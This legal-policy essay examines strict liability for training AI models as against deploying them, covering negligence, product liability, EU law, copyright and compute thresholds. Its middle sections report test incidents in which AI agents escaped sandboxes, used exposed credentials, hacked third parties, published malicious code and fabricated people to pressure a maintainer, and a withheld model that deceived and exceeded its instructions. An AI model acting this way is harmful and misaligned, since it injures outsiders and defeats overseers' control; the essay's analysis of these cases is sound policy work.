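# Strict liability for training an AI model rather than for deploying it

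## Training, weights, deployment and the kinds of liability

Strict liability for training an AI model is a proposed kind of legal rule that would hold a developer liable for a model because it trained that model, without requiring proof of carelessness. Most laws and bills on AI liability apply later, when a company sells or releases a model or a customer uses it. People propose applying liability at training for two reasons. A model can injure someone before its developer releases it, and some models may be too dangerous to make at all. Laws based on these two reasons would differ considerably, though people describe both as liability for training.

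### How a model comes to exist

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives y = 3x + 1 as an example of the simplest kind. A programmer could write the 3 and the 1 by hand, but a modern language model contains a vast quantity of such numbers, called weights. Nobody writes them by hand or can tell what they mean by looking at them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the nodes of a network.

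Developers find the weights by training. In the first stage, pre-training, they gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, rent computing power, choose the network's general layout and set the weights more or less at random. A learning algorithm then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. For example, if the model is y = wx + b and the training examples are x = 2, y = 7 and x = 3, y = 10, repeated corrections will move w towards 3 and b towards 1. Building a leading system from scratch this way now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

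Pre-training produces a model that mainly continues text, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. The scores may come from a second model trained on human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer.

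Each of these rounds produces a new set of weights, so "training a model" covers a series of acts over months, sometimes by more than one firm. Some of a model's abilities also come from outside training. Developers add ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that lets a model browse the web or operate a computer, and they let models compute for longer before answering. Neither step changes the weights, so a law based only on a model's weights can miss part of what the finished system can do.

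The next stage is testing, although in practice developers test throughout. Testers run the model to measure what it can do, such as find flaws in software or help with a pathogen, and how often it misbehaves. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, they have to let it try. Ramakrishnan notes that a little fine-tuning or scaffolding can raise performance sharply, so a developer may not know the full range of a model's abilities before release.

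Many firms then use the model internally, mainly to speed up AI research but also to test and monitor other models. Outsiders have no access to the model at this stage, but it may well be able to reach them through the internet.

A developer may release a model by giving a few chosen partners early access, or by selling access through a website or programming interface while the weights stay on computers it controls. It can then watch for misuse, block customers and correct faults it discovers later. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up all of that control.

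Because weights are files, a developer can't control copies that others hold. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and can fine-tune away the safeguards. The developer can delete its own copy, publish a warning or release a safer version, but the old copies will still work as before. This is true whether the weights were published or stolen, so firms guard the files. Ramakrishnan cites a news report that OpenAI staff, with armed security, carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

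### The kinds of liability

A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable in negligence. The cyclist must prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. Negligence applies by default to almost every risky activity. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it already covers AI companies that are careless in developing, storing or releasing a model.

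Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a court would ask whether the same driver was texting, speeding or drunk, but not whether her trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road. By analogy, a court would examine a developer's precautions but not the decision to train a poorly understood model. Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. He cites, among other authorities, *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Much of the case for strict liability depends on who is right, because a stricter rule adds less if courts can already find the decision to train negligent.

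Under strict civil liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Someone who keeps a pet tiger is liable when the tiger bites a visitor, however good the cage. American law applies the rule to "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting, though courts read the conditions for it narrowly. The visitor doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still prove the bite, so the owner owes no damages if the tiger never hurts anybody.

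Product liability covers those who sell or distribute defective goods. If a soda bottle bursts in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the maker pays without proof of carelessness. The field mixes strict liability with tests closer to negligence, though lawyers often call all of it strict. According to a note in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, influential guidance for American judges in 1998 moved claims about a product's design towards weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, aims to bring AI companies under product liability law.

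A strict-liability crime is an offence for which the prosecutor need not prove what the defendant knew or intended. In most places, a driver is guilty of speeding even if a faulty speedometer showed a lawful speed. "Strict" means something different here than in civil liability, and the crime need not have a victim. I suspect much of the confusion over training comes from this difference.

A regulatory penalty is a fine for breaking an official requirement, and it too requires no injury. A city can fine a restaurant for opening without a licence even if no customer fell ill. One bill before the US Senate would apply this kind of penalty to AI. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a company that deploys an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme would owe at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation.

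### Harm-based and creation-based rules

Under a harm-based rule, if a model causes harm, the developer must pay damages because it trained the model, whether or not it was at fault. Under a creation-based rule, making or keeping certain weights is itself the wrong, so the developer is liable as soon as the weights exist.

The proposals that name training most directly often make liability depend on harm. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states published by the Future of Life Institute, declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. However, it makes the developer liable only for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property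 damage within twelve months. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), the page that introduces the bill, likewise says the rule should apply to developers "IF they cause catastrophic harm". The bill also lets a state's attorney general seek civil penalties, but it forbids no particular conduct by developers, so it is hard to see what they could violate before such a harm occurs.

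Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes both a harm-based rule and a rule that training alone could break. The first would impose strict liability for "training and operating" highly general, capable and autonomous systems when the model or its outputs cause harm. The second would set hard legal limits on computing power, and a developer that exceeded them in training would break the law whatever the model did afterwards.

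In September 2026 two members of the US Congress announced a bill that would punish the creation of certain AI systems, whether or not they injure anyone. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), no person or entity could develop or deploy an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. It is unclear whether liability would be *strict*. Sanders and Casar specify no mental element, but they aim the penalties at anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, which suggests a deliberate act. A legislature could write a creation-based offence with or without a knowledge requirement.

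A rule can lack a harm requirement without being creation-based. The fine in the Senate testing bill applies even if no one is harmed, but deployment triggers it, so a company that trained a model without deploying it would owe nothing.

### One model from March to August

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in March, tests it in April, uses it internally in May, loses a copy of the weights to a thief in June and releases the model to paying customers in August. The table shows whether the laboratory would be liable for one possible injury at each stage. The release-based column shows the result under a rule like product liability, which requires a sale or commercial distribution. The creation-based column shows the result if the model belongs to the forbidden class.

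| Stage | Invented harm | Release-based rule | Harm-based rule | Creation-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, training | While practising a coding task online, the model wipes a stranger's server | No | Yes | Yes |
| April, testing | A computer worm written during a test escapes and does $40 million of damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| May, internal use | Posting as a sales agent, the model feeds a man's delusions and he attacks his brother | No | Yes | Yes |
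| June, theft | The thief uses the copy to shut down a hospital's computers | No | Yes, if the law still treats the laboratory as a cause | Yes |
| August, release | A customer's AI agent empties a third person's bank account | Yes, if the model counts as a defective product | Yes | Yes |
| No harm at any stage | None | No | No | Yes |

The April worm is adapted from a hypothetical by van der Merwe and colleagues, and the May sales agent from one by Ramakrishnan, who examines the gaps in product liability in detail. He argues that the April victim would still have no product liability claim if the laboratory had lent the model to an outside tester, because handing over a copy for private testing is not commercial distribution. An open-weight release in August would be a harder case than a paid one. Product liability might apply if the laboratory published the weights for commercial advantage,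 but almost certainly would not otherwise.

The table has no column for negligence, but negligence can apply in every month from March to August. Victims of the four harms before release can therefore already sue, and a harm-based rule would spare them from having to prove what the laboratory did wrong. That is a real advantage when the laboratory holds the evidence.

Whether the "yes" in the harm-based column holds under a particular statute depends on its drafting. The April worm did $40 million of damage, far below the $1 billion threshold in Tsalidis's bill, so its victims would have to prove negligence unless it also disrupted critical infrastructure. If the June attack did cross one of the bill's thresholds, the laboratory might argue that the dangerous activity is development, training *and* release, and that it had released nothing at the time. The victims would answer that the operative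 clause covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model" and does not mention release. A legislature could avoid this argument by stating that the statute covers stolen weights.

Every "yes" in the creation-based column refers to the same wrong, which the laboratory completed in March. If the laboratory had locked the weights away that month and never run the model again, it would still face punishment under a creation-based rule, but it would owe nothing under a harm-based one, however reckless the training had been. Neither a fine, which goes to the state, nor a prison sentence would compensate the victims of the June attack. They would need a separate right to damages, under negligence or under a harm-based rule enacted alongside the ban.

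## Harm before release, and where liability attaches now

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other people's computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. A model that its developer never meant to release did most of the damage. These incidents are good evidence that harm can come before release, but they are weaker evidence about training than they first appear to be.

### Break-ins during tests

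The most serious break-in came from OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's technical report describes an exercise called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran its models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own. It put them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no access to the public internet, and left out the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory, and on 8 July they began exploiting a flaw in that server to get online.

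Agents in several runs were looking for answers to the tasks they were being tested on, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might host them. They collected login credentials that users had exposed publicly. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a second, unnamed service to store credentials and attack code, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public.

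Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. On 19 July, an OpenAI alarm went off over activity inside the company's own network. OpenAI connected the two events the next day, a week after the intrusion. It had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day.

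A research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used was responsible for most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, but with safeguards the test version lacked.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and a longer assessment in September that added a fourth incident. All four arose in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mix-up between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

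| Model | Release status | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Version from before release | Broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General release | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Invitation only | Published a malicious package in the main public store of Python software; 15 systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
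| Internal research model | Unreleased | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic took far longer than OpenAI to detect its incidents. It found the first three on 23 and 24 July, and the earliest of them dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Strict liability would have been little use to them, because victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about.

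The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project, then invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

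This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the Institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and ended every run within about an hour. It found no resulting harm to anyone outside. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 was already available to customers at the time, but only by invitation.

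### Running a model and training it

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents show that an unreleased model can injure outsiders. The Institute's case is a near miss, so nobody would have a claim for damages even under a harm-based rule.

None of the three proves that negligence law would fail the victims. OpenAI has published a timeline in which staff let a test continue after a warning and restarted testing shortly after a serious compromise, which would be strong evidence for a plaintiff. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. But both companies chose to publish these facts. A victim of a less forthcoming developer would have to obtain them in court, and a rule that doesn't require proof of fault would help that victim much more.

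In each case, the immediate cause was somebody running a model that could reach the internet. A legislature could therefore make whoever runs a model, in a test or inside a firm, strictly liable for the harm it does to outsiders. A company that trained a model but never ran it afterwards would not be liable. This rule would cover the break-ins in all four of Anthropic's incidents and the one at Hugging Face, and it would put the cost on the party that controls the sandbox.

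Reinforcement learning involves running the model, so an agent can do damage during training while it attempts its tasks. OpenAI's report describes small examples from May. In one training run, an agent couldn't reach the source files it needed to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried and failed to break out through Artifactory. Five days later, an agent in another training experiment used someone's exposed Hugging Face token to search for a missing file. OpenAI evidently considers this kind of training hazardous. In its account of how it developed its Astra models, OpenAI reports that it paused some training for two weeks after the July intrusion and delayed a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements.

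A statute on "testing and internal use" would miss harm that a model causes during training if it left training out. A fairly simple fix is to cover every occasion on which a developer lets a model act, including during reinforcement learning. The rule would still exclude pre-training, because a model that is only predicting the next word of a text takes no actions in the world.

The Institute's test raises a harder problem because Anthropic trained the model and the Institute ran it. If the malicious code had got through, a rule on running models would have made the Institute liable, while a harm-based rule on training would have made Anthropic liable. There are arguments for both. The Institute accepts that its own design choices helped to produce the behaviour, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs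 where they had the instructions they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic's view of its own incidents moved in the same direction. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and discounted evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one. That would make negligence in training hard to prove, even though the difference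 between models suggests that training matters. The best argument for a harm-based rule on training may be that a developer shapes a model's tendencies, another party runs it, and no one can point to the careless step. A legislature could also make both parties liable and let them divide the cost of damages by contract.

Ordinary internal use can also cause harm. AISI's report warns of capable agents that exceed their authority "in an internal research or privileged-access setting". Such agents may already have passwords and permissions that an outside attacker would have to steal. On 19 July, during a test, agents running on another of OpenAI's unreleased models took administrator control of part of the company's cloud and set up connections that might have exposed internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block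 a model from internal use. But using a model internally still means running it, so a liability rule for running models would cover it.

Theft is different because the thief, not the developer, runs the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. After the July intrusion, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model to restricted storage, removed the other copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys, apparently out of concern about theft or misuse. A rule on running models would not make a developer liable for what a thief does, but a rule on keeping weights safe would, and negligence law already supplies a version of that rule. Either rule could apply to whoever holds the weights, including a cloud company that did not train the model.

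A liability rule can cover testing, internal use and theft without mentioning training. Naming the trainer as the liable party mainly settles who pays when several parties have handled the model.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is the opposite case, because OpenAI trained the model, found it inadequate and did not release it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, having planned to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (NPR, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against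 unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI owes nothing for this model under a release-based rule. It also owes nothing so far under a harm-based rule, but it could still become liable for as long as it ran the model or kept the weights. That continued exposure seems about right, since a model that deceives its users could also deceive OpenAI's staff.

A creation-based rule would fit the case badly. If the law defined forbidden models by capability or computing power, OpenAI might have broken it before anyone had finished the alignment tests, and withholding the model would not have undone the violation. If the law instead defined them by traits such as deception, OpenAI could have learned that it had broken the law only by testing the finished model. A legislature could soften the rule by giving developers time to report and delete forbidden models.

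Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. That is a strong argument for a regulator with power over releases, but a weaker one for liability at training. A regulator could have blocked the October launch without training liability, although a power limited to launches would have let OpenAI keep using the model internally.

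### Product liability and the need for a product on the market

American product liability depends on sale or distribution, so it does not apply to a developer that only stores weights on its own servers or runs the model for its own research. If Ramakrishnan is right that lending a model for private testing doesn't count as sale or distribution either, Anthropic would have had a good defense against a product claim over the Institute's test.

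Releasing a model first doesn't necessarily change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it helped break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running its own copy, without the safeguards on the version it sold to customers. Hugging Face's complaint would concern OpenAI's own use of the model, because the sales to customers didn't harm Hugging Face.

Hugging Face might also struggle to recover its losses. Product liability compensates for injury to people and for damage to property other than the product itself. It generally excludes purely financial loss, and courts apply a similar limit to many negligence claims. Stolen code, exposed passwords and a week of emergency work by engineers might all count as purely financial loss. A new statute could drop the requirement of fault and still leave Hugging Face with little compensation, unless the statute also listed the kinds of loss it covered.

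Hacking law doesn't fill the gap either. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access without authorisation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic intended their models to enter these systems.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, a question American courts have left open. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. A firm in Paris that used an unreleased model to run its customer service might therefore be liable even if it had never sold the model, while a laboratory that only stored the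 weights would not be. Testing is harder to classify, and there is no case law yet.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This would probably exempt a university that published weights for other researchers, but not a company that published them to attract paying customers. Only natural persons can recover under the directive, mainly for death, personal injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use professionally. Hugging Face is a company, so it could recover nothing even if OpenAI had released every model involved.

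### Duties that begin with training compute

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule about training. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers budget for computing power in advance, so the duty to notify can arise well before training ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Act, and notes there that its Preparedness Framework, by contrast, does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

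Crossing the threshold is lawful, however, and a provider can be fined only if it breaches its duties under the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives an injured person no claim for damages.

The Act's reach over models that developers never release is also unclear. The Act imposes duties on providers that place models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer that plans to sell in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission in the middle of training, while one that trains an equally large model purely for research may have no duties. Internal use falls in between. A recital, an explanatory note that precedes the Act's articles, would exclude a provider's own model if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service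 for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's software might well not qualify.

### Copyright, where training can already be a wrong

Under copyright law, a developer can already be liable for the act of training a model. Copyright owners control the copying of their works, and a developer usually copies works to build its training data. A model may also memorise a work so thoroughly that its weights amount to another copy.

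Liability for copyright infringement is strict, with some qualifications. In the United States, good faith is no defence, although it can reduce the damages. An owner who registered the work in time can usually claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving any loss. In Germany, a court can order an infringer to stop even if the infringer was not at fault, but damages require intent or negligence.

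The most far-reaching decision so far is *GEMA v. Suno*, which the Munich Regional Court delivered on 31 July 2026 (case 42 O 763/25). GEMA collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. Suno, an American company, sells a model that generates songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and that Suno did not dispute training on them. According to CMS, Suno argued that the model holds mathematical patterns and no recordings, that users' prompts are mainly responsible for the outputs, and that the American doctrine of fair use permits the training.

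The court largely rejected this. According to PPC Land, it ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them in the model as parameters and offering that model in Germany. Reed Smith (2026) adds that the court declared GEMA entitled to damages and held that compliance with the AI Act was no defence. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes the decision as the first European ruling that training conducted entirely outside the EU can create German copyright liability.

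The order to stop storing songs as parameters applies to the model's weights, and in that respect the decision resembles a creation-based rule. But its reasoning on training depends on what the model can reproduce. According to Morrison Foerster, unlicensed training infringes if relatively simple prompts can make the model reproduce the works. A developer whose model had learned from the songs without memorising them would have a much better case. The judgment was open to appeal, and Reed Smith noted in August that an earlier ruling for GEMA against OpenAI was already before a higher court.

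Other judges have disagreed, for different reasons. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an "infringing copy", because they did not store the pictures used in training. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that AI companies had copied books but held that fair use excused the training. One of them, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, stressed that authors with better evidence of damage to their market might win. The other, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Keeping that library would have been just as unlawful if Anthropic had never trained a model on it. Anthropic later settled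 the case for $1.5 billion.

That last case shows why copyright is a poor precedent for liability based on danger. The law already gives a song's owner control over copies of it, so a developer that copies the song without permission or an excuse such as fair use wrongs the owner even if nothing further happens. A court can identify the owner and the work, and can base damages on the licence fee that the developer should have paid.

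A developer can create a serious risk without harming any identifiable person. Suppose that training a certain model carries a one in a thousand chance of killing 1,000 people. The expected loss is one life, but not any particular person's life. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies, and no plaintiff can show a court a loss that the developer caused.

As a partial exception, some American states allow people exposed to a toxic chemical to recover the cost of medical check-ups before they fall ill. Those plaintiffs can prove their own exposure and show what the check-ups cost. Hugging Face could similarly claim the cost of replacing its passwords, because OpenAI's agents did get into its systems. Members of the public could not make such a claim merely because a dangerous set of weights exists on a server. If a legislature wants developers to be liable for the risk alone, it will have to create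 that liability by statute and define which training runs it covers.

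## Deciding which training runs the rule covers

A statute that said only "whoever trains a dangerous model is liable" would leave three questions open. Suppose one firm pre-trains a model, a second buys the weights and adds reinforcement learning, and a third owns the computers that both rent. The statute wouldn't settle which of them trained the model, how dangerous the model has to be, or whether the wrong happened when the run began, when the danger appeared or when the run ended. A legislature can settle the first question fairly easily by naming whoever directs each run and excluding the company that rents out the computers, but the other two are harder.

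Mistakes about which training runs are covered are much more serious under a creation-based rule. A developer whose harmless model is covered by accident would probably never owe anything under a harm-based statute, but could go to prison under a creation-based one. People who face that risk need to know whether a run is lawful, preferably before it starts.

A legislature could define the covered models by how much computation their training used, by dangerous abilities measured in testing, or by what the developer knew or intended.

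### Counting operations

The great attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can do the arithmetic in advance. For a standard language model, pre-training takes roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. A parameter is, for this purpose, a weight, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict a token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs

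6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

operations, just under the line of 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If the developer then spends 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is over the line. It crosses halfway through the reinforcement learning, and nothing about its behaviour need change at that point. California counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the total. A statute that counted only pre-training would leave this model out.

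For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on whether it counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. If Moonshot had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the formula would give about 5 × 10^26 operations using all the parameters and 1.9 × 10^25 using the active ones. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the computers would actually perform. A statute should therefore count operations performed and leave the formula for planning training runs.

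Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they will nearly always know whether pre-training will cross the compute threshold. Reinforcement learning is less predictable because a developer may extend it for as long as the results keep improving, but software can track the compute used and stop the run before it crosses the threshold.

The number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover an enormous model that is good only at translation and miss a small one that is good at designing viruses. It also doesn't account for the capabilities that scaffolding adds to a model.

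*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the legal test in the EU's AI Act is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its data, its autonomy and its number of business users. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to act on most of these criteria. That vagueness may be tolerable when the consequence is a duty to assess risks and report incidents, but it would be unfair in a criminal statute.

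### What falling costs do to a fixed line

AI is getting cheaper quickly, but the best-known figure doesn't measure the cost of training. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a 13-fold fall each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

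These are the costs of running a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that these costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year. A model that costs a billion dollars to train might answer questions for almost nothing, so neither estimate shows how quickly the computation needed to train a dangerous model is shrinking.

A threshold based on training compute becomes less reliable as models get cheaper to run, because a lower price can make a model more hazardous without any change to its weights or the compute used to train it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on each try. If the price falls to a thirteenth of what it was, the same money buys 13 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%.

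Training is also becoming more efficient. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot estimated that it trained Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, measured by the improvement from a given amount of compute. With that gain, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 4 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

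Nobody has a reliable figure for how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling across the field. In a LessWrong debate titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, one participant considers sixtyfold a year too high and threefold too low. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. If it falls sixtyfold, the model will take less than 3 × 10^22. Even at the slower rate, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within a few years, because it would miss dangerous models trained with less compute. Cheaper chips also let more firms afford runs above 10^26 operations, so the threshold would increasingly cover unremarkable models.

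An agency could lower the compute threshold from time to time. This is simple enough under a harm-based rule. But if a creation-based rule also forbids keeping weights, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would immediately make it illegal to keep models that developers had trained lawfully, unless the agency exempted old models or allowed time to delete them.

### Measuring a dangerous ability

A capability test directly addresses what people fear. A statute could, for example, cover any model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. It would then cover small specialised models with that ability and exclude large harmless ones. But someone has to design the test and set the threshold, and which models the statute covers depends heavily on the test.

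A statute that used the phrase "able to exploit browsers" would invite argument about which test results count. Testers reached different impressions of Kimi K3, for example. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% in a government evaluation, ahead of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Irregular, which used other tasks, found K3 strong on self-contained problems, including browser exploitation.

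Whether the rule covers a training run could also depend on whether testers turn off the model's safeguards. NIST, the American standards agency, turned them off when it tested closed American models, as OpenAI did in its own hacking tests. This is sensible for a rule about training, because somebody who steals a model's weights doesn't also get the filters that the company runs around the model. It would also mean that a company could break the law by training a model whose public version refuses every dangerous request.

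Before a run, a developer can only forecast the model's abilities from earlier models and smaller trial runs, and such forecasts are unreliable for particular skills. During the run, the ability may emerge gradually, so the date of the violation depends on the threshold score and how often the developer tests. After training, better scaffolding or a little fine-tuning can raise the score further. A model could be classed as safe in March and dangerous in October because someone else had published a better tool for it, even though the developer had done nothing in between.

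A statute can reduce this uncertainty by specifying when testing must happen, such as at the end of pre-training and at set points during reinforcement learning, and which tools testers must give the model. If someone discovers a dangerous ability later, the statute could require the developer to report it and secure the weights, without making the developer guilty of having created them.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

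In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and described how it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. The model is K3 with substantially more compute spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot's site, Kimi. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this later training grew, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

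Moonshot wanted to publish the weights, so it removed the security material from both places and kept the general coding work. It then measured the effect with an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

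| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports these figures, which show that a developer's choices during training change the hazard. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the additional training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

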